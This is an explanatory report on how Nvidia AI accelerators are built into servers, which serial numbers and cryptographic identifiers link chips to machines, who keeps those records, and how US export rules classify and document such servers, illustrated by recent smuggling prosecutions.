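# Tracking AI chips once they are built into servers

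## How an AI chip is built into a server

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts exports of AI accelerators to China and some other countries based on the performance of the individual chip. However, buyers mostly receive these chips already mounted inside servers, and the people who check where the chips went mostly check servers.

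A criminal case in New York illustrates the difficulty of tracking chips by the labels on their servers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers full of Nvidia GPUs to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, one of the defendants and a broker prepared a rented warehouse for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. They allegedly unpacked non-working replicas of the servers, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, stuck these onto the replicas and their boxes, and repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's packaging. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China. The charges are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

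Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), dates the inspection to December 2025 and identifies the GPUs involved as Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200. Servers for these models commonly hold eight GPUs, so an inspector in such a warehouse reads the label on a metal case and infers from the model name that eight controlled chips are inside. The reliability of that inference depends on how the chips got into the server and who kept a record of it.

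### From die to module

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no chip factories. The *Business* chapter of its annual report, filed in early 2026, names the companies that do the manufacturing. Two foundries, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, make the silicon wafers. Each wafer yields many dies, the bare rectangles of silicon that do the computing. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and a packaging process called CoWoS joins die and memory on a shared base. The resulting package is what most people picture when they hear "chip". Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, assemble and test the final products.

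Nvidia is the customer at all of these steps. It sometimes places orders it cannot cancel, or pays deposits to hold capacity. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reported billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, with the extra supply due from 2027 through 2028. Chips are easy to trace at this stage because, although many factories handle the accelerator, they all work to one company's orders and no outside customer has bought it yet.

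According to Nvidia's annual report, its data-centre products typically reach customers as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules", all of which are larger than a package. A module is a small removable board that carries one packaged accelerator and the circuits that feed it power. Nvidia calls its own format SXM. The module is the last stage of assembly at which each unit contains only one accelerator.

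### Eight modules on one baseboard

The modules sit on a baseboard, a large board that connects them to each other and to the rest of the machine. Nvidia sells a baseboard with eight modules under the name HGX, and a server built around one is called an HGX server. Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard*, a service manual page for one such server, describes a board with eight sockets, numbered SXM 1 to SXM 8. A trained technician lowers each module into a socket and tightens its screws in stages to a specified torque. Eighteen more screws hold the loaded board to a plate inside the server.

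The technician then refits the parts that go on top of the board, which are three cold plate modules (metal plates that carry cooling liquid), the cables, the power assembly, the main processor assembly, the fan cage and two top covers. An inspector who wants to see the eight modules has to remove all of these parts again.

Lenovo's *Parts list* for a server with H100 or H200 GPUs lists the GPU, the baseboard and the "GPU complex" separately, and reserves all three for trained service technicians. A repair can therefore replace one GPU and leave the rest of the server unchanged. A GPU's position can also have more than one label. On the B200 machine, the module in socket SXM 2 appears as slot 24 in Lenovo's management controller, the small computer that reports on a server's parts even when the main system is off. Nvidia's software tool lists the same module as number 2.

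### The assembly levels

Server makers grade their work on a scale from level 1 to level 12, usually written L1 to L12. The lower levels cover metal and plastic parts. In *Server Manufacturing Levels Defined*, a guide by the American integrator AMAX, level 1 covers single parts and level 3 ends with an empty chassis. The levels that matter for accelerators start at 6. The table combines AMAX's account with *Server Manufacturing Levels* by Gigabyte, a large Taiwanese server maker.

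| Level | What the factory has at the end | Accelerators inside? |
|---|---|---|
| L6 | "Barebones" server: chassis, motherboard, power supply, cooling | Often none, or an incomplete set |
| L7 (AMAX only) | Barebones server plus add-on cards | Yes, if the order includes GPU cards |
| L10 | Complete, tested server | Yes |
| L11 | Rack of servers with switches, power and cabling | Yes |
| L12 | Several racks working as one cluster | Yes |

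These levels are trade usage, not a fixed standard. Gigabyte warns that the scope of each level varies with the manufacturer and the product, and the two guides differ. AMAX's guide has GPU cards installed at L7 and processors and memory at L9, while Gigabyte's has all of them installed at L10. Under both guides, an L6 machine can be called a server but contain no controlled chip.

The levels of assembly are also carried out in different countries. Wiwynn's *Supply Chain Topology*, a map from another Taiwanese manufacturer, places board and chassis work (L5 and L6) in Tainan in Taiwan and Johor Bahru in Malaysia. It places the assembly of complete servers and racks (L10 and L11) in Mexico, Czechia and Johor Bahru, and marks key components as shipping direct. An accelerator may well be installed in its chassis in a country where neither was made.

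Taiwanese companies account for 80% of server shipment volume, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company. The manufacturers DIGITIMES covers include Foxconn and Wistron, which Nvidia also lists as subcontractors. The same firm can therefore handle an accelerator twice, first for Nvidia and later when it builds a customer's server.

### Cards, eight-GPU servers and 72-GPU racks

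Some accelerators are plug-in cards rather than modules on a baseboard. These cards fit a standard expansion slot, are sold singly and are easy to remove. A server with such slots may hold several GPU cards or none, so its model name alone does not show how many accelerators it has. The number in an HGX server is more predictable, because the baseboard has eight places and normally ships with all eight filled.

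The NVL72 links 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in one liquid-cooled rack that works as a single machine. The GPUs sit in compute trays, flat servers that slide into the rack like drawers. A rack of Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, has 18 trays, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*, so each tray holds four GPUs and two processors. The whole rack weighs nearly two tons.

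Racks are a poor unit for counting AI chips because the number of chips per rack varies. Gigabyte sells an eight-rack cluster with 32 servers and 256 GPUs, or 32 GPUs per rack, which is less than half the 72 in an NVL72 rack.

Prosecutors face the same problem with units. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the government counts accelerators, seeking forfeiture of 50 H200 GPUs. Taiwanese prosecutors counted servers when they charged nine people in August 2026. They said 74 servers had reached China and another 56 were still in Taiwan, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). If each of the 74 held eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, the total is 592 accelerators. Like the warehouse inspector's estimate, this total assumes a standard configuration.

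### Does Nvidia now build the trays itself?

Before Vera Rubin's launch, JP Morgan analysts forecast that Nvidia would start supplying finished L10 compute trays, with processors, GPUs and cooling already fitted, instead of leaving partners to build their own boards and cooling. Tom's Hardware, which reported the forecast in *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*, described the information as unofficial.

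Company announcements since then fit the forecast but do not prove it. Nvidia reports Vera Rubin racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other cloud companies, from a supply chain of more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. It also describes the tray as a modular Nvidia design supported by more than 50 system and component partners. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) named Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Supermicro and Lenovo as manufacturers of Vera Rubin servers. EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026) reported that in November ASUS showed a 72-GPU rack under its own model name. A company that installs ready-made trays in a rack, cables it and tests it could fairly call itself the manufacturer, so these announcements do not show whether the companies build their own trays. It is plausible that Nvidia supplies finished trays,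 but the evidence is still an analysts' report.

If the report is right, the integrator starts work on these systems at L11, assembling and testing racks without installing any GPUs. The first list of which GPUs are in which tray would come from Nvidia or its contractor, and the integrator would know only which tray went into which rack. That could make tracing easier, since Nvidia already knows which chips it made, but only if someone combines the GPU list with the integrator's records. The process for HGX servers and plug-in cards would not change.

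### Who sells to whom

The chipmaker designs the accelerator and has it made. The integrator builds it into a server. A distributor buys and resells without building anything, and the buyer runs the machine or rents out its computing power. The industry divides integrators into original equipment manufacturers, which sell under their own brand, and original design manufacturers, which design and build machines that others often sell or use under their own names.

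Nvidia's direct customers include integrators and distributors, so the company that runs the chips is often at least one sale removed from Nvidia. Ownership usually moves with the hardware. For example, TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Gigabyte buys Nvidia processors and integrates them into finished servers. Gigabyte then sells the servers. A large cloud company can also buy the chips itself and send them to a manufacturer for installation, in which case the manufacturer never owns them.

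Nvidia keeps some control over where its chips go even when another company builds the server. After a second US indictment over Supermicro servers, Nvidia said that the would-be smugglers had failed its due diligence and "did not receive GPUs from us", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Taiwanese prosecutors accuse an Nvidia manager of "authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs". Both accounts suggest that Nvidia looks at the intended customer before it supplies chips for an order. Nvidia knows less precisely where the chips end up. Its *Segment Information* estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers in fiscal 2026, but this figure covers revenue by region, not the location of particular machines.

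The New York case shows how long the chain can get. Prosecutors say the manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to the Southeast Asian company that had ordered them. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went to China. Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, but the company is not a defendant.

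### Why governments want to know, and what tracing means

Governments care where these chips go because they regard computing power as a military resource. The U.S. Department of Justice says the American rules reflect a formal finding that transfers of advanced accelerators to China pose an unacceptable risk to national security. In the department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a federal prosecutor in Texas called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority." Nvidia disputes the policy, arguing in its annual report that shutting it out of China has helped competitors build up customers and developers worldwide. Even if more sales were allowed, governments would still need to know who has the chips. In February 2026, for instance, the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of H200 products to specific customers in China. Such a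 licence means little unless someone can tell whether those customers are the ones using the chips.

Traceability is the ability to tell where a given unit is now and who has held it. Counting units is a weaker check, because a warehouse can hold the right number of servers but none of the ones the exporter shipped, as the New York prosecutors allege happened. To trace a unit, an investigator needs an identifier, such as a serial number, and a record of each handover.

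Records often cover only part of a server's route. In November 2026 Gigabyte said that the serial numbers of servers reported to be in Shanghai matched machines it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte said it did not know how the servers had got from that customer to Shanghai. The system in question held 72 accelerators, and a match on the server's serial number accounts for them only if none have been replaced since it left the factory.

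## The serial numbers on chips, boards and servers, and who keeps them

Gigabyte could link the Shanghai servers to a Malaysian customer because it had records of the serial numbers on the servers it sold. The accelerators inside and the boards that hold them have their own serial numbers. Different companies assign these numbers at different stages of production. To find a server's chip numbers from the server's own number, an investigator needs a record that contains both.

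The table lists the main identifiers, from the silicon outwards. The last column shows which hardware each number stays with when someone takes the machine apart.

| Identifier | Where it is | How to read it | Power needed? | What it stays with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die number (ECID) | Fuses in the silicon | Test pins on the circuit board | Yes | One die |
| GPU serial number | Printed label and board electronics | By eye or with software | Only for software | The board that carries the GPU |
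| GPU UUID | Electronics only | Software | Yes | One GPU |
| Cryptographic key | Inside the chip | Only indirectly, by attestation | Yes | One GPU |
| Baseboard serial | Board electronics | Management controller | Yes | The baseboard, whichever modules are on it |
| Server serial | Printed label, usually also electronics | By eye or with software | Only for software | The case, or just the label |
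| Rack serial, as newer Nvidia systems report it | Probably rack electronics | Software on a GPU or switch | Yes | The rack |

### The number in the die

A foundry can give every die its own number, usually called an electronic chip ID or ECID. The engineering standards body IEEE defined a common format in 2013. According to IEEE-USA InSight, an online magazine for American engineers, the number encodes the factory, the wafer and the die's position on it, and a manufacturer can add fields for speed and temperature grade. Counterfeiters were replacing the ink markings on cheap chips with those of expensive ones, and the standard's backers wanted to stop them by using a number inside the silicon, which remains when the ink is erased.

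The foundry writes the ECID during wafer testing, before packaging, by blowing tiny fuses on the die. An inspector can later read it without opening the package, through the chip's test port, a set of four or five pins on the circuit board. A blog post by nacicankaya, *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, explains why the number is hard to forge. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so someone with electrical access could spoil an ECID by blowing more fuses but could not set it to a number of their choice. To do that, they would have to strip off the package and rebuild the circuitry with a focused ion beam, which leaves traces that a laboratory can look for.

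The ECID is less useful for tracing AI chips than this suggests. SC Media, a security news outlet, describes its use as "far from universal", though it has been adopted for processors and other complex chips. The blog post's claim that TSMC numbers its dies and keeps the list is an inference from industry practice, and the post cites no TSMC or Nvidia document that confirms either point. IEEE-USA InSight put the price of a reading tool at under $250, but the tool has to reach the test pins, which in a finished server are probably under the same cold plates and covers as the module. A B200 package also contains two GPU dies, so it would have two die numbers, which complicates counting.

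### The GPU's serial number and UUID

Most people identify an Nvidia GPU by its serial number. Nvidia prints the number on a label and stores it electronically, so nvidia-smi, its command-line tool for monitoring GPUs, can read it. In the tool's manual, Nvidia describes the stored number as globally unique, unchangeable and identical to the printed one.

Nvidia's *Device Queries*, a reference for programmers, defines a GPU's serial number as that of the board on which the GPU sits. In an HGX server that board is the module, so each serial number identifies one accelerator. Where several GPUs sit on one board, they may share a serial number, so a list of serial numbers from such a machine could have fewer entries than the machine has GPUs. Nvidia's manual recommends other identifiers to users who need consistency. If someone moved a GPU package to a different board, its old serial number would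 stay with the original board.

The UUID (universally unique identifier) belongs to the GPU. It is a long code that Nvidia also describes as unique and unchangeable, but it does not appear on any label. An investigator therefore cannot get it from a photograph of a module, which can show the serial number, or use a software log that lists only UUIDs to identify hardware by its labels. On a working server, nvidia-smi prints the UUID and serial number together, along with another unique 64-bit number that Nvidia calls the Per Device Identifier (PDI), so anyone who saves that output can later match one identifier to another.

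### The key inside the chip

Anyone can print a genuine serial number on a label or write a program that displays one. A cryptographic key is much harder to copy, because a device can prove it has the key without revealing it. This proof is called attestation. The person checking, or their software, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU adds it to a report on its own condition and signs the report with its private key. The checker then verifies the signature and looks up Nvidia's certificate for the matching public key. Because the random number is new each time, an old answer fails the check.

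According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a wiki page by a security software company, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 during production and issues a certificate for the matching public key. For the rack-scale GB200 system, Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes keys inside the main chips and in separate security chips, and states that only the device can access its key. Outsiders have had trouble checking the design in detail because public specifications were lacking, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece it together from scattered sources.

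The key identifies a chip more reliably than any printed number, but it does not identify the server. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything that an attestation result contains, including the hardware model, driver and firmware versions, certificate status, whether debugging is on, and an identifier for the device. The identifier is the UUID in the oldest version of the format and a field called Universal Entity ID in the two later versions. None of the three has a field for the serial number of a server, chassis or rack. The newest version has an optional list of the GPU's connections to Nvidia's switch chips, which is the closest any version comes to giving a location.

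A buyer could create the missing record of which chips are in which server. Intel runs an attestation service that forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia for checking. One request can cover up to eight Nvidia GPUs, enough for a whole HGX server, and returns separate details for each. If the buyer saved the result with the server's serial number, the record would tie eight attested chips to one machine. Anyone relying on that record would still have to trust whoever typed in the server's serial number.

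### Baseboards and servers

The baseboard has its own serial number, which a management controller can read electronically. The number does not change when a technician replaces one of the eight modules, so a matching serial is good evidence that the board is the same but weaker evidence that the chips are. Software can also report each module's position. Lenovo's *H100/H200 GPU problems*, a repair page for an eight-GPU server, matches each module ID with a numbered socket, so a record could list the exact socket of every chip.

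A server can have more than one serial number on its outside. Supermicro's rack-mounted machines have a system serial number at the back, next to the connectors, and a chassis serial number on the side by the sliding rail, where it is hard to see once the server is in a rack. The motherboard has a third number on its own sticker. Supermicro's help page also shows where to find the serial numbers of memory modules, power supplies, hard drives and riser cards. The page does not cover GPUs, although they are usually the most expensive parts in an AI server.

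An inspector and an exporter who are both asked for "the serial number" could easily record different ones. Sales and warranties normally rely on the system serial, but it is the easiest to separate from the hardware. The New York prosecutors allege that someone used a hair dryer to move one to another machine.

### Racks that report their own serial number

In Nvidia's newer rack systems, software can read a GPU's location from the GPU itself. Nvidia's *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t*, another reference page for programmers, lists fields for the chassis serial number, the slot, the tray, the node within the slot and the GPU's number within the node. The nvidia-smi tool prints the same information. Nvidia describes these fields as specific to compute trays, so an ordinary HGX server may well leave them empty.

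Lenovo's *GPU problems*, a repair page for the 72-GPU GB300 rack, includes output from 30 March 2026 with all of these fields filled in. The GPU's serial number is 1652725032738 and the chassis serial number is 1822725187334. The GPU is in slot 26 and tray 16. Both numbers refer to the same drawer, but they differ because only the slot count includes the trays that hold network switches. One command on a running machine therefore linked the chip to its rack, which is hard to do from written records.

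"Chassis" here seems to mean the whole rack, because an older edition of Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* described the slot as a position "in the rack", where the current page has "chassis". The switches in the rack also report a chassis serial number. According to a switch manual (Nvidia, 2025), the rack's cable cartridge, the block of cabling that connects the trays, contains a small memory chip with its serial number, part number, slot and tray index, and date of manufacture.

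The trays probably get the chassis serial from hardware like this, though that is unconfirmed. If they do, a tray moved to another rack will report the new rack's number, and the field will show where a GPU is now but not where the integrator first installed it. That would be useful for an inspection but less useful for reconstructing a sale, unless somebody saved the earlier output.

It is also unclear whose numbering the chassis serial follows. On current systems it has 13 characters, the same length as Nvidia's GPU serials. Nvidia's switch documentation gives the example 999WWYY123456, where WWYY appears to stand for the week and year of manufacture. If so, both serial numbers in Lenovo's sample would indicate week 27 of 2025. This reading of the date code is a guess from a handful of samples, but the shared format suggests that the chassis number in a Lenovo rack follows Nvidia's numbering,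 not Lenovo's. The customer's paperwork would show a Lenovo serial number, so someone would still have to match the two.

### Reading GPU serial numbers in practice

In October 2023, Nvidia (2023) published a short guide, *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU*. It covers the A100 and H100, as well as the A800 and H800, the versions Nvidia made for China. The guide describes several ways to get the number and shows how much each depends on the state of the server.

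The simplest way to find a GPU's serial number is to read its label. On a card, the label is on the rear plate, near the bracket that fastens the card to the server, and has a bar code for scanners. Nvidia says every GPU has a visible label, whatever the model. That is true of a card outside a server, but a module for a baseboard has no such bracket, and its label is hidden until someone takes the server apart.

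On a running server with an operating system and Nvidia's driver installed, one nvidia-smi command prints the serial number of every GPU. In Nvidia's example, a machine with three GPUs returns three 13-digit numbers. On Windows, the Nvidia control panel also shows the serial numbers. The command is by far the easiest method for the owner of a data centre, since a script can run it on thousands of servers. It can't identify GPUs in sealed boxes in a warehouse, because the server has to be running.

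A user can read GPU serial numbers through the server's management controller, without going through the operating system. Nvidia gives instructions for Dell, HPE and Lenovo controllers. Dell's shows all the GPU serial numbers in one column, while on HPE's and Lenovo's the user has to open the entry for each GPU. Nvidia warns that some servers have no management controller and that some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers.

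Programs can also query a controller over the network through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. Nvidia called its Redfish support for serial numbers "a relatively new BMC feature" (the BMC is the management controller) and told readers to ask their hardware vendor whether it worked. The guide prints two sample responses. One describes a baseboard and has entries for the board, product and chassis, but the chassis part number and serial number are blank. The other describes a GPU, whose serial number is the same as the baseboard's.

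Two different parts should not share a serial number, so the samples almost certainly contain filler. The blank chassis fields show only that the format permits an empty entry. Real servers may still have a chassis serial, and the system in the GB300 output from 2026 reports one. For HGX servers, though, the blank does point to a practical difficulty. The baseboard is not yet in a chassis when it leaves Nvidia's contractor, so the integrator has to fill in the field.

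Even a capable controller that can run on standby power may need the rest of the server to be on. Dell explains in a support article, *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* (last updated in May 2026), that its controller by design does not list the GPU baseboard when the server is off. The article applies to three of Dell's GPU servers. A controller that stored an earlier list could still display it, but that list would describe the server as it was when it last ran.

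Since Nvidia wrote its warning, developers of OpenBMC, open-source software for management controllers, have added a feature that fetches serial and part numbers from Nvidia GPUs. It retries three times if a GPU fails to respond, and the developers have tested it on a GB200 system.

Repair staff already use these numbers to connect GPUs with servers. When a customer reports a fault, nvidia-smi identifies the bad GPU but may not make clear which slot it is in. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* tells technicians to search for the serial number or UUID in the server's support log, which lists the cards by slot. A manufacturer that receives such a log has a list of the GPUs in one server on one date, though probably nobody has thought of it as a tracing record.

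### Who holds which number

The foundry probably holds the die numbers, and its list could one day be used to count all the AI chips in existence, but it has no reason to know which servers the chips go into. Nvidia has the GPU serial numbers. It also issues a certificate for each chip's key, so it must be able to tell which devices it has certified. Nvidia's contract manufacturers see the package, module and baseboard being put together.

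Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* describes a standard data format for recording this kind of assembly, from wafer to package, circuit board and finished system. The format comes from SEMI, the chip industry association. A company that uses it can record which component went into which product and link its own parts list to the deliveries it received from suppliers. SEMI also began work on a standard for recording custody as goods pass from one company to the next, but Huntley reports that it decided to build consensus in the industry first.

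The integrator assigns the server serial number. For HGX servers and plug-in cards, it is also the first company to have the chips and the server in the same building. It records which numbered parts went into which machine in the as-built list, normally the only document that links a chip identifier to a server serial number at the time of sale.

A distributor handles closed boxes and needs only the numbers printed on them. The buyer has the running machine, so it is best placed to read all the serial numbers, but it can operate the machine without reading them. Cisco's setup instructions for one of its GPU servers begin with a check of the server's identity in the management controller. The operating system comes two steps later, then a check of the hardware inventory, and the GPU software only at step six. A buyer who fills in the asset register on the first day will have the server's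 serial number but may have nothing on the GPUs. Nvidia's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* shows that an administrator who adds a rack by hand in Nvidia's cluster management software starts with the rack's number and floor position, then adds an entry for each node.

### Looking up the parts in a server

Integrators let customers see some of the records they keep. Lenovo's *The SXM5 GPU Model parts list* directs customers to a support website where they can enter a server's serial number and view its parts. This is meant to help them order spares, which requires part numbers. A part number identifies a type of component and is the same on thousands of identical modules, whereas a serial number identifies a single module. Lenovo's page offers a "listing of parts" and does not mention the serial number of each part. A lookup like this could confirm that a server should contain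 H100s but could not identify the individual chips.

The parts list linked to a server's serial number sometimes doesn't even make clear how many GPUs the server has. In July 2025 a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) customer asked for help with this on the company's forum, in a post titled *Interpreting BoM for Configure-to-Order Server* (DSMayer, 2025). The customer had entered a server's serial number on HPE's parts website and was trying to work out how many GPUs it had. The list had three entries for Nvidia's A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, each with a different part number, in quantities of one, three and one.

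If the entries describe separate cards, the server has five GPUs. If they are different names for the same goods, it may have three, or one. An HPE employee did not explain the entries but suggested checking the invoice, looking in the management controller or the operating system, or opening a support case so that HPE could consult its internal records.

This thread gives a fair picture of what an outsider can learn from a server serial number, though it is only one forum thread about an older server, and HPE may know exactly what its factory installed. The public list was ambiguous, and the fuller record was available only on request. The employee offered to look up "complete details of the number of GPUs" but did not mention GPU serial numbers.

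### An order of 100 servers

To see what happens to the serial numbers, suppose a cloud company buys 100 HGX servers through a distributor. Nvidia's contractors deliver 100 baseboards, each with eight modules already installed, to the integrator, which builds one baseboard into each server.

The order contains 800 accelerators, so there are 800 GPU serial numbers, 800 UUIDs and 800 keys. There are also 100 baseboard serials and 100 server serials. The table shows how many of these a typical set of records would contain. The entries are assumptions about ordinary commercial practice, and a careful company could record more.

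| Record | Server serials | Baseboard serials | Chip identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's production records | 0 | 100 | 800 |
| Integrator's as-built list | 100 | 100 | 800 if the factory scans each module, otherwise 0 |
| Invoice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Packing list | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer's inventory | 100 | 0 | 0, unless the buyer collects them |

The invoice lists a model, a quantity and a price. If it specifies eight GPUs per server, a reader can calculate that the 100 servers contain 800 GPUs, but cannot identify individual ones. The packing list includes the 100 server serial numbers so that loading dock staff can check off the boxes, and the buyer copies those numbers into its inventory for accounting and warranty claims. By the time the servers leave the integrator, the paperwork no longer includes any of the 800 chip identifiers, although they are all still in the hardware.

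The as-built list makes it possible to recover the chip identifiers, even if it doesn't contain them. If the factory scans only the baseboards, the integrator can look up which baseboard went into server number 57, and Nvidia can look up which eight modules were on that baseboard when it shipped. Together they can identify the eight chips, which neither could do alone, but the answer is right only if nobody replaced a module after the baseboard left Nvidia's contractor.

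Without the as-built list, there is no record linking each chip to its server. An investigator who finds server 57 in the wrong country might learn from Nvidia which 800 accelerators went into the order, but could not tell which eight were in that server. If one of the 800 chips turns up on its own, its serial number may lead to the order, but the chip could have come from any of the 100 servers.

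The buyer can easily rebuild the list by running nvidia-smi once on each of the 100 servers and saving the output next to the server's serial number, which gives 800 lines of text. Reading the printed labels instead would mean uncovering 800 modules. The list describes the servers only as they are on that day. If someone exchanged a module between the factory and the data centre, the list would contain the replacement's number, and only a comparison with the integrator's or Nvidia's records would reveal the change.

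## What export law controls and what customs records show

Every list in the 100-server example belongs to a company. Governments also collect records from exporters, who apply for licences and file export declarations, and from importers, who declare goods at customs. These forms describe the product that crosses the border, which is usually a server rather than the chip that the law controls.

### How US law defines a controlled chip

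The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps a list of controlled goods. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI accelerators come under ECCN 3A090, which covers any chip whose performance reaches certain thresholds, regardless of brand or model.

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to 3A090 give the formula:

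TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the formula starts with a 2. Most accelerators work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length puts 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on one scale.

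Take Nvidia's H200. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The notes to 3A090 count performance without sparsity, which is half as much, or 1,979 trillion. This number already treats each step as two operations, so it takes the place of "2 × MacTOPS" in the formula:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

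At 16 bits the H200 does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the answer is the same.

PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a short summary of one of the rules, lists TPP thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the stricter half of the entry, 3A090.a, whatever its size. The lower thresholds apply together with "performance density", which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a manufacturer could avoid the control by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one. The H200's TPP is more than three times the top threshold, so the chip falls under 3A090.a regardless of its density.

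### One chip is enough to control a server

A second entry, 4A090, extends the control to computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain such chips. It covers a baseboard with the chips installed just as it covers a finished server. A single chip that meets 3A090.a brings the whole machine under 4A090.a, so a server with one H200 gets the same classification as a server with eight.

Many AI servers have a different number because they encrypt data, and encryption products have their own entries on the list. BIS (2023) therefore added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine existing entries, for products that reach the performance levels of 3A090 or 4A090. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives "servers classified as ECCN 5A992.z" as an example. Without the ".z", 5A992 covers ordinary mass-market products with encryption,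 so only the suffix distinguishes an AI server's classification from that of many harmless goods.

### When a shipment needs a licence

A controlled server needs a licence only for some destinations. The 2025 guidance describes a licence requirement for a long list of countries that includes China but not close American allies. BIS normally starts from a presumption that it will refuse applications for China.

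BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal in January for some chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. BIS now reviews these applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. An application to send an H200 server to China from Taiwan or Malaysia still faces the presumption of refusal.

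According to *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, an article by WireScreen, which tracks Chinese businesses, BIS issued further rules on 16 November 2026 requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, described the requirement more narrowly, as applying to chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Either way, some exporters to Southeast Asia now have to apply for licences they did not need before. This matters for tracing because a licence application contains more information about the chips than an export filing does.

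### What exporters have to report

Before most commercial shipments leave the United States, the exporter or its agent files Electronic Export Information with the government. eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, the regulation's online text as of August 2026, lists every field in that filing. BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* lists those for licence applications. The table compares the fields relevant to tracing.

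| Information | Export filing | Licence application |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN | Yes, where the rules require one | Yes |
| Tariff code | Yes, ten digits | No |
| Model number | Only if the description includes it | Yes |
| Quantity | In the tariff schedule's unit | In the unit the trade commonly uses |
| Value | Value at the US port | Unit price and total price |
| Recipient | Ultimate consignee and any intermediate one | Purchaser, consignees and end user |
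| Total computing power | No | Yes, for AI chips and servers |
| Chips per server | No | No separate field |
| Serial numbers of servers or chips | No | No |

The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods, which may not be the company that will run them. If a foreign distributor buys servers for stock and the exporter does not know the final customer, the distributor is the ultimate consignee. The exporter must also choose one of four consignee types. If it chooses "reseller", an official can at least see that the goods were likely to move again.

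BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* requires exporters of ".z" products to start the description field with ".z", a mark specific to AI hardware. Officials can search for the mark to find shipments that contain controlled chips, but it doesn't show how many chips there are.

All this covers only goods that leave the United States. American law also controls server shipments between foreign countries, but these do not produce an American export filing. In the New York case, the American filings would show the servers' trip to Taiwan and nothing after it. Servers built in Taiwan or Malaysia would not appear in the filings.

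### Working out a chip count from a licence application

The licence form has no box for the number of chips, but applicants have to supply a figure from which it can be calculated. CustomsMobile's *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, a copy of the regulation from August 2026, requires applicants to state the total TPP of each item, which they get by adding up the TPP of every chip. For 100 servers with eight H200s each, the total is 12,665,600. An official who knows the model can divide that by 15,832, the TPP of one H200, to get 800 chips.

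Applicants must also attach a purchase order or equivalent contract, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity in that order. The order may well list the number of GPUs per server, which would provide a check on the arithmetic.

It is not certain how strictly BIS applies these instructions. The paragraph on TPP refers to per-country limits on computing power from a January 2025 rule, which the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind. The text was still in the regulation in August 2026, but some of it may be left over from that rule.

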